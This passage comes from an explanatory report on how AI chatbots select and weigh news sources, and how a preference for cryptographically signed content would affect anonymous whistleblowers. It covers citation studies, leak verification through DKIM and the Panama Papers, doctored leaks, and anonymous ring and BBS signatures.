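OpenAI's models took most of their news citations from a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of them and the Associated Press 12.2%, and the top 20 outlets together received 67.3%. The top 20 received 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. The Gini index, which is 0 if every outlet gets an equal share and approaches 1 if one gets everything, was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity scored higher than Google, even though its top 20 had a smaller share, because it also cited many outlets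 only once or twice.

Concentration has some benefits. News agencies do much of the original reporting that other outlets copy, and Yang classed 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations as high quality. But a local paper that first reported the spill would be less likely to appear. Users put little pressure on companies to change this. When they compared two answers, they preferred longer ones, but neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news measurably affected their choice.

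For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four chat assistants about 100 disputed claims on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They used the assistants' ordinary websites, with web search switched on.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sources, among those with a rating | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
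| Low-credibility sources, among those with a rating | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Citations to fact-checking sites | 27% | 24% | 35% | 16% |
| Citations to social media | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so even a small share of unreliable sources put a disinformation site in 15% of its conversations. Some of the disinformation sites the assistants cited were Russian propaganda outlets. In GPT-5's slower "thinking" mode, the share of low-credibility sources fell from 2.2% to 0.4%.

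The researchers took their claims from fact-checking articles, which probably inflates the share of fact-checkers. The credibility figures also leave out unrated sites, so a new site that published a genuine leak would count neither for nor against an assistant.

Later evidence suggests that an official look can still mislead. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings, published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited a site that resembled a local newspaper but had political backing. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Even if those publishers signed every article, readers would still need to know who funds them.

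### Changes that nobody announces

Measurements of live products go out of date quickly. Reddit, where most people post under lasting usernames, is one of the web's largest collections of pseudonymous testimony. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), the tracking company Promptwatch found that Reddit supplied 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August. The share dropped below 1% by 14 August and then averaged 0.52%, down 86%. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 31% in Google's AI Mode and 11% in its AI Overviews.

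Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could explain part of the drop. But Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026), which uses a different company's data, reports an 89% fall in one week, while the figures for other social networks barely changed. This makes a measurement error much less likely.

The cause of the fall remains unclear. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) notes that it began on 8 August, the day ChatGPT changed how it sends out search queries. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked for a new instruction discouraging the use of Reddit and found none, but he pointed out that OpenAI hides the instructions it gives ChatGPT. OpenAI may have judged Reddit unreliable, or the fall may be a side effect of a technical change, and a user couldn't tell which.

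Klonick and DiResta also describe an earlier fall in September 2025, from roughly 10% of ChatGPT's citations to around 2%. A popular explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, though some analysts doubted that this explained the whole drop. If that explanation is even partly right, a minor technical change at Google removed many ordinary people's accounts from ChatGPT's answers.

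These shifts affect established sources too. In October, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that government health, research and regulators' sites had climbed in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explanatory sites had fallen. A month later, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) described falls of up to 90% in ChatGPT's citations to major publishers whose Google rankings had remained stable. A company could also introduce a preference for signed pages without announcing it, and outsiders would have to infer it from changes in the citations.

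### A true event that chatbots denied

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, WIRED asked several chatbots about it, including the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that such reports probably came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Gemini got it right.

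CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) offers a better explanation than WIRED, which blamed the age of the models' training data. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably failed the first time because it did not search. Searching costs money and takes time, so automated systems determine which questions need it. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

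This was a single event, and the companies have replaced their models since. But it shows a risk for anyone with surprising news, including a whistleblower. The chatbots doubted a true claim because it didn't fit what they had already learned, much like the listeners described earlier who trust sources they already agree with. The chatbots got the story right within days because the capture of a president soon fills every news site. If only one memo describes a solvent spill, a chatbot that wrongly doubts it might never be corrected.

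Better source weighting can't help when a chatbot doesn't retrieve any sources. Southern reports that ChatGPT produced most of its answers to logged-out free users without searching.

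## How are anonymous leaks checked, and what would a preference for signed sources do to them?

If a leaked memo about a solvent spill reaches a reporter before it reaches a chatbot, the reporter can test it without a signature, and without naming the sender or even knowing who sent it. Reporters look for contradictions inside a document, compare it with public records, look for a second source and ask the people it accuses for comment.

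### How reporters checked the Panama Papers

In early 2015, someone using the name John Doe offered the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* internal files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. According to the newspaper's account, which Worldcrunch published in English, the source wanted no money, insisted on encrypted messages and refused to meet. Frederik Obermaier, one of the two reporters who first handled the leak, told Scroll.in that they never spoke by phone either. He considered this the source's best protection, because nobody could force the reporters to reveal a name they didn't know.

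The reporters therefore had little chance to investigate John Doe's record or motives, and had to concentrate on the files. Obermaier's colleague Bastian Obermayer and Gerard Ryle, director of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), already held about a million Mossack Fonseca documents from an earlier source. ICIJ's *The story that rocked the world* describes how Ryle went to Munich and spent hours with the newspaper's team comparing these with the new files, which matched. The match was strong evidence that the new files came from the firm, since a forger would have had to know what was in the old ones, but it couldn't establish that every new file was unaltered.

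The newspaper also compared the data with public registers, witness testimony and court rulings, according to InDaily's *Rich and famous identified in massive tax haven leak* (2016). Partners in other countries checked it against local records. When the name of Iceland's prime minister turned up, the Icelandic reporter Johannes Kr. Kristjansson went through thousands of bankruptcy records, as ICIJ's *Cracking the veil of secrecy* recounts.

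The size of the leak made it easier to test for internal consistency. The leak eventually reached 11.5 million files, including emails, spreadsheets, passports and company records. Anyone who invented a shell company would have had to forge several kinds of matching records, with dates and signatures that agreed.

Finally, the reporters sent Mossack Fonseca several written requests for comment and received two general statements. In the first, which ICIJ published, the firm said it merely helped incorporate companies and checked its clients thoroughly. Asking for comment gives the accused a chance to point out a forgery. If a company defends its conduct but never calls the documents fake, that is some evidence that they are genuine, but it is weak because lawyers often advise clients to say as little as possible.

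More than 100 media partners spent a year on all this. Checking the memo would be a much smaller job, but there is also less in it to check. A reporter could find out whether the plant has a tank with that number, ask the water company for its readings from 11 March, look for a second employee who saw the spill, and show the memo to the company. A chatbot could search public records for some of this, but it can't normally ring an employee at home and promise to keep the conversation confidential.

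### When a leak carries the institution's signature

Leakers rarely sign what they leak, but a leaked email often has a signature anyway because the sender's mail server added one. The system responsible is DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a standard for fighting spam and forged sender addresses. Specter, Park and Green, in *KeyForge*, describe how it works:

1. An organisation makes a key pair and publishes the public key in the domain name system, the internet's address directory.
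2. Its mail server signs each outgoing email with the private key. The signature normally covers the whole message and some of the headers, which record details such as the sender and date.
3. The receiving server looks up the public key and verifies the signature.

People who send and read the emails seldom notice this. But the signature stays in the mailbox, and anyone who later obtains the email and the public key can repeat the check.

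In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. One implied that Donna Brazile, a Democratic Party official, had given the campaign debate questions in advance. Brazile suggested that someone had doctored the email. Errata Security (2016), a computer security blog, rejected this and explained how readers could verify the email using its DKIM signature. WikiLeaks also relied on these signatures, and Specter and colleagues say that checking leaked emails this way has become standard practice among journalists.

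A signature can be much more informative here than on a press release. In the earlier example about falsified waste-water tests, verifying the signature on the company's denial hardly changed the resident's estimate. Now suppose that an internal email admitting the falsification appears online with a valid company signature. Companies seldom write false confessions to themselves, so the probability of such an email might be 0.04 if the accusation is true and 0.0002 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then

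0.04 / 0.0002 = 200

and the resident's estimate rises from the original 2% to about 80%. These figures are invented too, but the reason for the difference is general. A company has a motive to issue a denial whether or not it is true, and no obvious motive to send this email unless it is.

A DKIM signature identifies the mail domain, not the person who wrote the message. Jon Callas, one of DKIM's designers, pointed out in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (2016) that someone who has broken into an organisation's mail system has probably also taken its signing key, and could then sign forgeries with any date. The risk is smaller when a large provider such as Google holds the key and the thief has only one user's password. The signature on a reply also covers the older messages quoted below it, but it proves only that the replier's server sent them in that form.

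A failed check proves even less. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains that some mail servers make small changes to messages, such as adding a space at the end, which makes the check fail. Old emails often fail too. A chatbot that treated failure as proof of forgery would therefore reject many genuine emails.

### Should mail providers publish their old keys?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote *KeyForge*, thinks DKIM's lasting signatures are a mistake. A spam filter needs a signature to stay valid for only a few hours, or perhaps days. Because it stays valid for years, a thief who guesses someone's password gets their private messages along with proof that they are real, which is useful for blackmail. Green wants Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge a signature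 on an old email, so the signature on a stolen email would no longer prove it was real.

*KeyForge*, a more elaborate version of this idea, keeps one long-lived public key and, after a set delay, releases information that makes past signatures forgeable. Its designers think changing DKIM keys very often would be unworkable, because administrators often update the public records by hand and other computers keep old copies. In their tests, KeyForge signed messages faster than DKIM with a common type of key and used 42% less bandwidth per message.

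Publishing the keys would deprive journalists of a quick way to check leaks. If the relevant keys had been public in 2016, Brazile's suggestion would have been harder to refute. In *Re*, a post on a personal blog, Johnson (2023) concedes that publishing keys could make valuable leaks from companies and governments less credible. Johnson still supports it, arguing that everyone uses email but only occasional leaks benefit the public. Johnson also notes that courts can demand server logs and stored mail, so publishing the keys would do little to protect a company in a lawsuit.

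Specter and colleagues acknowledge that the theft of Democratic emails might have happened even without DKIM, since people would have tried to verify the emails by other means. That reasoning holds for a leak that interests every newspaper in the country. But if an employee has one incriminating email and no reporter willing to spend a week checking it, the signature may be the best evidence that person has.

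Time-stamps could partly resolve the conflict. An employee who receives the email today could submit its hash to a time-stamping service before the key becomes public, and later prove that the message existed when outsiders couldn't have signed it. A thief who breaks into the mailbox next year couldn't do this for old messages. But a stronger version of *KeyForge* is designed to prevent this proof too, by letting recipients request forged emails addressed to themselves.

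If old keys were published, any AI system that checked email signatures would also have to know when each key became public. Otherwise, a forger could use an old key to sign a fake email and pass the check.

### Doctored leaks

Leaked documents warrant suspicion even when most of a collection is genuine. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) examines documents that hackers stole from David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Russian government. In October 2016, Satter entered a password on a fake Google page. About two weeks later, CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, posted several documents from his account. Most showed no sign of changes, but somebody had rewritten one.

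The original was Satter's report on an investigative journalism project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. It listed 14 articles. The altered version listed 24, and most of the new ones were about corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin. Several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The forger also removed references to Radio Liberty, which made a list of the broadcaster's own output look like a secret programme to pay Russian journalists and activists. Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, then quoted people who called the document evidence of a CIA plot to start a revolution.

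Comparing this document with public records could have made it look more convincing, because almost all the added articles were real. Citizen Lab exposed the changes by getting the original from Satter. A signature covering the original file would also have exposed them, but CyberBerkut posted screenshots, which don't carry one. When a leaker offers only screenshots of an email, it makes sense to ask for the original file. The leaker can have an innocent reason to withhold it, since the file may reveal who leaked it.

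CyberBerkut had earlier posted files from the Open Society Foundations, a US-based grant-maker, that had been altered to make Navalny's anti-corruption foundation look like a grantee. The forger made small mistakes, putting a sum of money in a column for dates and leaving the word "an" before a plural. A careful reader might have spotted these, but the decisive evidence was again an unaltered copy, this time from a second leak and from the foundations' staff. Citizen Lab couldn't conclusively link the operation to a particular Russian government agency.

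A later case that was harder to settle began in 2020, when the *New York Post* published accusations based on data from a laptop that reportedly belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) describes how the newspaper gave a portable drive with a purported copy of the data to Green and another security expert, Jake Williams. They verified nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails by their signatures. They found no clear evidence of tampering, but people had handled the drive so badly that the experts couldn't reach a conclusion about most of its contents. Some copies that circulated later were more suspicious because, according to CBS News, they seemed to contain data that someone had added after April 2019.

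For the emails it wrote about, the Washington Post checked whether the experts could verify the signature and whether outside information confirmed the email. Swedish government records confirmed messages about office space that Biden had rented, and bank documents supported others. This is a sensible model for AI systems too. The signatures on 22,000 emails are good evidence about those emails, but they don't guarantee that another file in the same folder is genuine. A retrieval system that labelled a whole collection "verified" would make it easy to hide one altered document among thousands of genuine ones.

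### One memo, three routes

Suppose a retrieval system scores each page by multiplying its similarity to the question by a fixed prior for its source, the same kind of formula that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested on ten health questions. The prior is 1.0 for a source with a trusted signature and 0.4 for any other source. The resident asks whether the plant spilled solvent on 11 March. The memo describes exactly that, so its similarity is 0.90. The company's denial is a general statement about its environmental record, so its similarity is 0.55. The table shows the results when the memo reaches the web by different routes.

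| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's signed denial | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| The memo, posted directly online | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| An article about the memo in a newspaper that signs | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| The same article in a newspaper that doesn't sign | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| The memo as a company email, if the system ignores email signatures | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
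| The same email, if the system gives email signatures full weight | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

If the memo is posted directly, it ranks below the denial. To outrank it, the memo would need a prior above 0.55 / 0.90, or about 0.61. Any signed page with a similarity above 0.36 also outranks the memo, even if that page barely answers the question. Such pages might include the company's annual report and a press release about its charity run. With five pages like these, the memo would again miss a five-page cut-off.

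It is reasonable to trust anonymous leaks somewhat less. Obermaier told Scroll.in that most of the messages he receives from people offering secret documents are worthless. But this prior is fixed, whereas a reporter revises their opinion of a document as the checks come in. The memo would still score 0.36 even if three engineers confirmed the tank number and the water company's readings showed solvent on 11 March.

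A newspaper article about the memo easily outranks the denial if the newspaper signs its work and is on the system's trust list. The article deserves a high ranking only if reporters checked the memo first, and the system relies on them to have done so. An article from a local newspaper that checked the memo just as carefully but never installed signing software would score 0.32, less than the memo by itself.

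If the safety manager sent the memo through the company's mail server, the leaker could post the original email with the signature from the company's key intact. A system that checks only for Content Credentials wouldn't recognise that signature, but one that gave email signatures full weight would rank the memo first.

This route can be dangerous for the leaker. The signed part of an email often includes the list of recipients, which the leaker can't delete without breaking the signature. If the manager sent the memo to three colleagues, the company has only those three and the manager to question. Anonymous signing methods are designed to avoid this exposure.

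Giving every signed email a prior of 1.0 would also be a poor general rule. Gmail signs messages for anyone with an account, so a hoaxer could get the same prior in minutes. It would be better to tell the model which domain signed the message and let it weigh the signature accordingly. If a company disowns a memo, a signature showing that its mail server sent the memo on 12 March is useful evidence, while a Gmail signature provides almost none.

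### The power of intermediaries

With these priors, a leaker who can't supply a signed email, or can't safely publish one, needs a newspaper on the trust list. This has advantages, because newspapers can check documents, leave out private details and protect their sources. Obermaier gave two reasons for not publishing all the Panama Papers: German press law, and the risk that the files would identify John Doe. ICIJ adds in its FAQ that much of the data was private and of no public interest, and that it vets outside partners and looks for experienced investigative reporters who are willing to share their work.

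These policies are sensible, but they let a small number of people decide what the public sees. At present, a leaker whose documents are rejected can post them online and hope people find them. A strong preference for signed sources would make this much less effective at reaching people who rely on chatbots, so editors' decisions would matter more.

Editors do reject important stories. ICIJ's *Panama Papers Source Offers Documents To Governments, Hints At More To Come* (2016) includes a statement from John Doe, which the newspaper authenticated. Doe wrote that editors at several major media outlets had reviewed some of the documents and decided not to cover them, and that WikiLeaks repeatedly failed to answer its tip line. This is one person's account, and Obermaier didn't know whether Doe had approached the others before or after his newspaper. But ICIJ describes a similar reaction to its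 own pitch. Ryle spent months trying to interest an American national broadcaster. At the final meeting, about two months before publication, one of the producers asked what else Ryle had, even though the reporters had by then followed $2 billion into offshore accounts linked to Putin.

These editors could have turned the files down without any bad motive. Obermaier suggested that the files were hard to understand without experience of offshore finance. The Guardian's editors initially thought that ICIJ had already done the definitive stories on tax havens, though they soon joined the project. The Panama Papers were published despite the rejections because other organisations accepted them. In 2022, ICIJ counted more than $1.36 billion that governments had recovered.

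Journalists working on a leak sometimes have a conflict of interest. The files named media owners, including the owner of a Ukrainian newspaper whose regular contributor worked on the project. Obermaier argued that involving many outlets protects against this, because if one journalist won't write about an employer, dozens of others can. That protection depends on the outlets deciding independently. If a trust list has ten newspapers but two owners, a leaker might have only two real chances of being published.

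The memo concerns one plant and one river, so an international consortium is unlikely to take it on. A local newspaper is the natural outlet, but it may have only two reporters and sell advertising to the chemical company. If the newspaper declines to publish the memo, a system with these priors will base its answer to the resident's question on the company's denial. The system could reduce this problem by raising a document's prior when independent evidence confirms details in it, wherever the document is posted.

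### When a summary drops the anonymous source

Even if a signing newspaper publishes the story, a chatbot may change what the story says. Suppose the article reads, "The plant spilled solvent on 11 March, according to an anonymous source who supplied an internal memo. The company denies this." A chatbot might shorten this to "The plant spilled solvent on 11 March." The resident no longer knows that the claim depends on an unnamed person, and the newspaper appears to have stated as fact a claim it had carefully attributed. A badge beside the citation would still correctly show that the newspaper's signature is valid, because the signature covers the original article and not the chatbot's sentence.

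The chatbot could also make the opposite mistake and report only the denial. This is plausible because all the models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred information with a named source to information without one. But the models in that experiment had to choose between two facts, which is a different task from summarising an article that contains both sides.

None of the studies of AI answers discussed so far measured how often summaries drop an anonymous attribution. A test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write versions of the same article that differ only in whether the claim comes from a named official, an unnamed employee whose documents the newspaper has checked, or an anonymous post. They could then have different AI systems summarise each version, and count how often the summaries drop the attribution and how often they drop the claim. The test would need to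 distinguish between the last two sources, because a summary that described the employee's account as "unverified claims online" would also mislead the reader.

Losing the attribution can cause further errors if somebody publishes the summary. Another chatbot might find both the summary and the original article and count them as two reports of the spill, with no indication that both depend on the same unnamed person.

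## Can a whistleblower sign without being identified?

Cryptographers have known since 2001 how one member of a group can sign a document so that anyone can verify that a member signed it, but nobody can tell which one. This would suit the safety manager, who needs readers to believe the memo came from inside the plant but could be fired if the company found out who sent it. However, today's tools for checking Content Credentials can't read such signatures, and an employer can often identify a leaker without looking at the signature.

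### How an ordinary certificate exposes the signer

C2PA signatures use X.509 certificates, the same format that secures websites. Each certificate has its own serial number and public key, which makes signatures linkable, as Paquin explained in *Privacy for C2PA signers* in March 2026. The authority that issued a certificate can always recognise it, and may have a record of who received it. Anyone else can see when two files carry the same certificate, even if it contains no name. If the manager's phone used one certificate to sign both a picture of the spill and a birthday picture posted under the manager's real name, a colleague could match the two in seconds. A signing method is unlinkable if nobody can connect two signatures, or a signature and a person, in this way.

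C2PA certificates normally identify a product rather than a person, so a person's name usually enters the record through an optional addition. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines this addition, which lets a person prove control of a digital identity and state what they did to the file. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reviews ways to connect commercial and government identity systems to these records.

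Organisations that want their own signing certificates can't stay anonymous either, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide by the certificate authority SSL.com.

### Surveillance through Content Credentials

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, describes in *Human Rights In Standards* (2025) how it has worked inside C2PA to get human rights considered in the standard. In July 2026 it released a critical report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, built around seven invented scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) recounts several of the scenarios.

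In one example, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. The software attaches these details to every file she exports unless she turns this off in an advanced menu, which she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are organising and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

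The second scenario is harder to guard against. A human rights organisation removes its name from footage of war crimes, but the record still identifies the software that signed it. The organisation openly signs its videos from safer countries with the same software, and services that index such records make the software's signature searchable. Since hardly anyone else in the conflict zone uses that software, a government can use the signature to work out who filmed the footage.

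People who check a file can also leave traces. A checking tool may contact an outside server, which then has a record of who verified which picture, when and from where. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) mentions a scenario in which someone is refused a job for verifying content that a government disliked. Signing can leave similar records when the software requests a time-stamp. According to WITNESS, C2PA's specifications include no consent mechanism or way to opt out of this.

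The scenarios are fictional, so they aren't evidence that any government has done these things, but they rely on features that the standard allows. C2PA's own *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists possible abuses of its system, including laws that force journalists to identify themselves.

WITNESS still supports provenance technology. Its *Trustworthy by Design* calls for governance, accountability and human rights safeguards alongside the technical standard, and urges companies and governments to act while the system is still taking shape. The scenarios also suggest that software could leave names out unless the user adds them, and that tools could check files without contacting a server. The downloadable lists of revoked certificates that Golaszewski's team proposed would help with offline checking.

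### Removing details from a signed record

C2PA already lets people remove some details after signing. The software deletes an assertion, such as the location, but leaves its hash in the signed claim. The signature still verifies, and readers can see that an assertion was removed. Signers can also encrypt assertions rather than delete them.

Redacting a photo's location protects a photojournalist in a war zone, but readers then lose the evidence of where the picture was taken. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes a prototype that replaces the exact location with a zero-knowledge proof that the camera was within a chosen distance of a public point. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden value has some property without revealing the value, as when someone proves they are over 18 without giving a date of birth. On a laptop,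 the prototype took 0.64 seconds to create a proof and 0.22 seconds to check one.

The paper's formal definition covers a proof about a hidden location, but it doesn't include a check that the camera signed that location's hash. Without that check, a dishonest editor could prove that an invented location was in the right country.

A leaker could also discard the whole provenance record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and most uploads remove it. The file wouldn't stand out, because most content has no such record, as Castellanos and Santos (2026) point out in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* But an invisible watermark left in the file could still lead to a stored copy of the record.

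### Four ways to hide the signer

Redaction leaves the signer's certificate in place. Paquin compares four ways of dealing with the certificate itself.

| Method | What the reader learns | What the issuer can learn | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | The same key signed these files | There is no issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificate | A holder of a valid certificate signed this file, but not which other files they signed | Which certificate it issued, and possibly to whom | Yes |
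| BBS signature | Only the facts that the signer chooses to show | Nothing that identifies the signer | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | The certificate was valid and came from a trusted authority | Nothing that identifies the signer | Partly |

With a self-signed certificate, people vouch for their own key. This works for a pseudonymous blogger, who can put the certificate on a website so that readers can recognise later posts. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, which accompanied the first version of the standard, suggested self-signing for people who couldn't get an ordinary certificate. It also suggested a private "address book" where readers could store signers they trusted. Self-signing would do little for the safety manager, who has one memo to publish and needs to show a connection to the plant.

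Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 already uses a new key and a one-use certificate for each picture, so outsiders can't link two pictures by comparing certificates. Google's certificate authority verifies that the request comes from a genuine phone running the genuine camera app, without asking for a user account. The phone can also create its own time-stamps without contacting an outside server.

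Lynch and Hanna say that Google can't link the pictures to one another or to a person. Paquin's analysis is less reassuring, because an issuer can still recognise each certificate. Both accounts can be true. The certificates are designed to protect against outsiders, but the protection against Google depends on its policy of not logging information such as IP addresses, and a government could order a company to start keeping logs.

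An employer could also issue one-use certificates. Paquin's earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, notes that these would let signers prove they belong to an organisation, but that managing all the keys would be difficult. The bigger problem for a whistleblower is that the employer could record who received each certificate.

BBS signatures are designed to remove this danger. The issuer signs a credential listing facts about a person, such as their name, employer and role. For each document, the person's software creates a new proof that is tied to that document and shows only the chosen facts, such as "works for the chemical company". Even the issuer can't tell whether two proofs came from the same credential. The Internet Engineering Task Force is working on a BBS standard, but C2PA doesn't support BBS for its main signature. Adding a BBS credential to an ordinary C2PA record wouldn't help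 much, because the required X.509 signature could still reveal the signer.

The fourth method works with existing certificates. The signer signs normally, and software then replaces the identifying parts of the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that nobody has changed the file, that the certificate was valid when the software anonymised it, and that a trusted authority issued it. A newspaper could use this to publish a source's signed video without exposing the source. The newspaper would still have the original, which identifies the source, so a cautious source would anonymise the file before sending it.

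This method can only prove facts already recorded in the certificate. A phone's certificate could show that a genuine camera app took a picture of the memo, but it couldn't show that the photographer worked at the plant.

### How a ring signature works

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced ring signatures with the example of a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would identify the minister, while an unsigned message would give the journalist no reason to believe it came from the cabinet. Older group signatures don't solve the problem either, because they rely on a manager who can identify the signer and who might answer to the prime minister.

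A ring signature has no manager. The signer needs only their own private key and the other members' public keys, and doesn't have to ask anyone's permission. Anyone can use member *i*'s public key to turn a number *xᵢ* into another number, *yᵢ* = *gᵢ*(*xᵢ*), but only member *i* can reverse the calculation. Suppose the manager is member *s* of a ring of *r* employees. To sign the memo *m*, the manager's software does the following:

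1. It hashes the memo to get an encryption key, *k* = *h*(*m*).
2. It picks a random starting number, *v*.
3. For each of the other employees, it picks a random *xᵢ* and computes *yᵢ*.
4. It works out the only value of *yₛ* that satisfies the ring equation below.
5. It uses the manager's private key to turn *yₛ* back into *xₛ*.
6. It publishes the memo with the list of public keys, *v* and all the *x* values.

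The ring equation is

*Eₖ*(*yᵣ* ⊕ *Eₖ*(*yᵣ₋₁* ⊕ … *Eₖ*(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*) …)) = *v*

Here *Eₖ* encrypts a number with the key *k*, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The calculation starts from *v*, uses one employee's number at each step, and must end at *v*. To check the signature, a reader computes the *y* values from the published *x* values, hashes the memo and checks that the equation holds.

Someone without any of the private keys can choose *x* values freely, but in practice can't make the calculation return to *v*, because that requires reversing one of the *g* functions. The finished list doesn't reveal which employee signed, because for any given *k* and *v*, every valid list of *x* values is equally likely whoever the signer is. A reader with only the signature therefore has a 1/*r* chance of naming the signer, however powerful their computer. Someone who later broke the underlying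 encryption could forge new ring signatures but still couldn't identify who had made the old ones.

Each extra member of the ring adds only one or two multiplications, but also makes the signature longer, because it has to list everyone. With 2,048-bit keys, the signature for a ring of 200 would be roughly 100 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph.

The harder requirement is that the employees have suitable public keys and readers can reliably tell whose they are. Otherwise, a hoaxer could generate 200 keys and label them with names from the company's website. The method also casts suspicion on 199 colleagues who never agreed to take part.

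Rivest and colleagues describe an optional way for the signer to claim authorship later, for instance after the prime minister has resigned. The signer generates the other members' *x* values from a secret seed and reveals the seed when it is safe. If the signer keeps the seed on a laptop, anyone who seizes the laptop can also use the seed to prove who signed.

### How an employer can still find the leaker

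If the signer belongs to a ring of 200 employees, the company has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing who signed. If only six of them had access to the memo, the chance rises to 1 in 6, because the company can rule out the other 194.

A real investigation in 2017 followed this course. Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had mailed a classified report to the news site The Intercept. According to the FBI agent's affidavit (Garrick, 2017, *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*), the news outlet gave the agency a copy while preparing its story. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried the printout away. An audit found that six people had printed it. The agency then examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet.

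A ring signature naming every NSA employee would not have kept Reality Winner from being identified. Graham Cluley's *How The Intercept might have helped unmask Reality Winner to the NSA* points out that most newer printers also leave patterns of nearly invisible yellow dots on each page, although traces on work computers revealed far more, according to Fortune (2017). The case also complicates the advice to show a leaked document to the organisation it accuses. Reporters can instead ask about the contents without handing over a copy.

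The text can be just as revealing. The memo's tank number and its account of the instruction to keep quiet might narrow the suspects to the people in one meeting. A company that expects leaks can also give each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it.

Signing itself creates further risks. If the manager signs on a work laptop, the company's software may record it, and a court can order an issuer to hand over its files. The CA/Browser Forum (2022), which sets rules for website certificates, reduced the time issuers must keep certain records to two years. These rules don't cover C2PA certificates, but they show that an issuer may still have records long after a leak. With a BBS or ring signature, such records would show who was able to sign, but not who did.

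The employer may also control the credential, and could refuse to issue one or cancel everyone's after the first leak. A signature that doesn't involve the employer avoids this, but checking tools may not accept it. Unless the maintainers of trust lists accept anonymous credentials, an AI system that ranks sources with trusted signatures higher would treat the manager's signed memo like an unsigned page.

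### How much is "a verified employee says" worth?

A proof of employment would rule out hoaxes by outsiders. How much this helps depends on how many hoaxes come from outsiders.

In the earlier example about falsified waste-water tests, an anonymous insider report had a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.005 = 20, which raised the resident's estimate from 2% to about 29%. Suppose that outsiders write four-fifths of the false reports, and that honest and dishonest employees are equally willing to sign. With a proof of employment, the likelihood ratio becomes

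0.10 / 0.001 = 100

and the estimate rises to about 67%. If outsiders write only one-fifth of the false reports, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.004 = 25, and the estimate reaches only 34%. A verified employee therefore deserves more belief than an unsigned post in both cases, but if most hoaxes come from employees with a grudge, the difference is small.

The proof also doesn't show that the employee was in a position to know. They could be a salesperson in another country. Proof that they are one of the six people responsible for the tanks would be much more convincing than proof that they are one of 200 employees, but it would also make them much easier to identify.

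Rivest and colleagues designed the original ring signatures so that nobody can link two signatures by the same person, which means one employee can pose as many. If the manager signed two memos in different styles, an AI system that treated the memos as independent would raise the probability from 67% to more than 99%. The safe rule is to count any number of such signatures as one source, even though several employees may have come forward.

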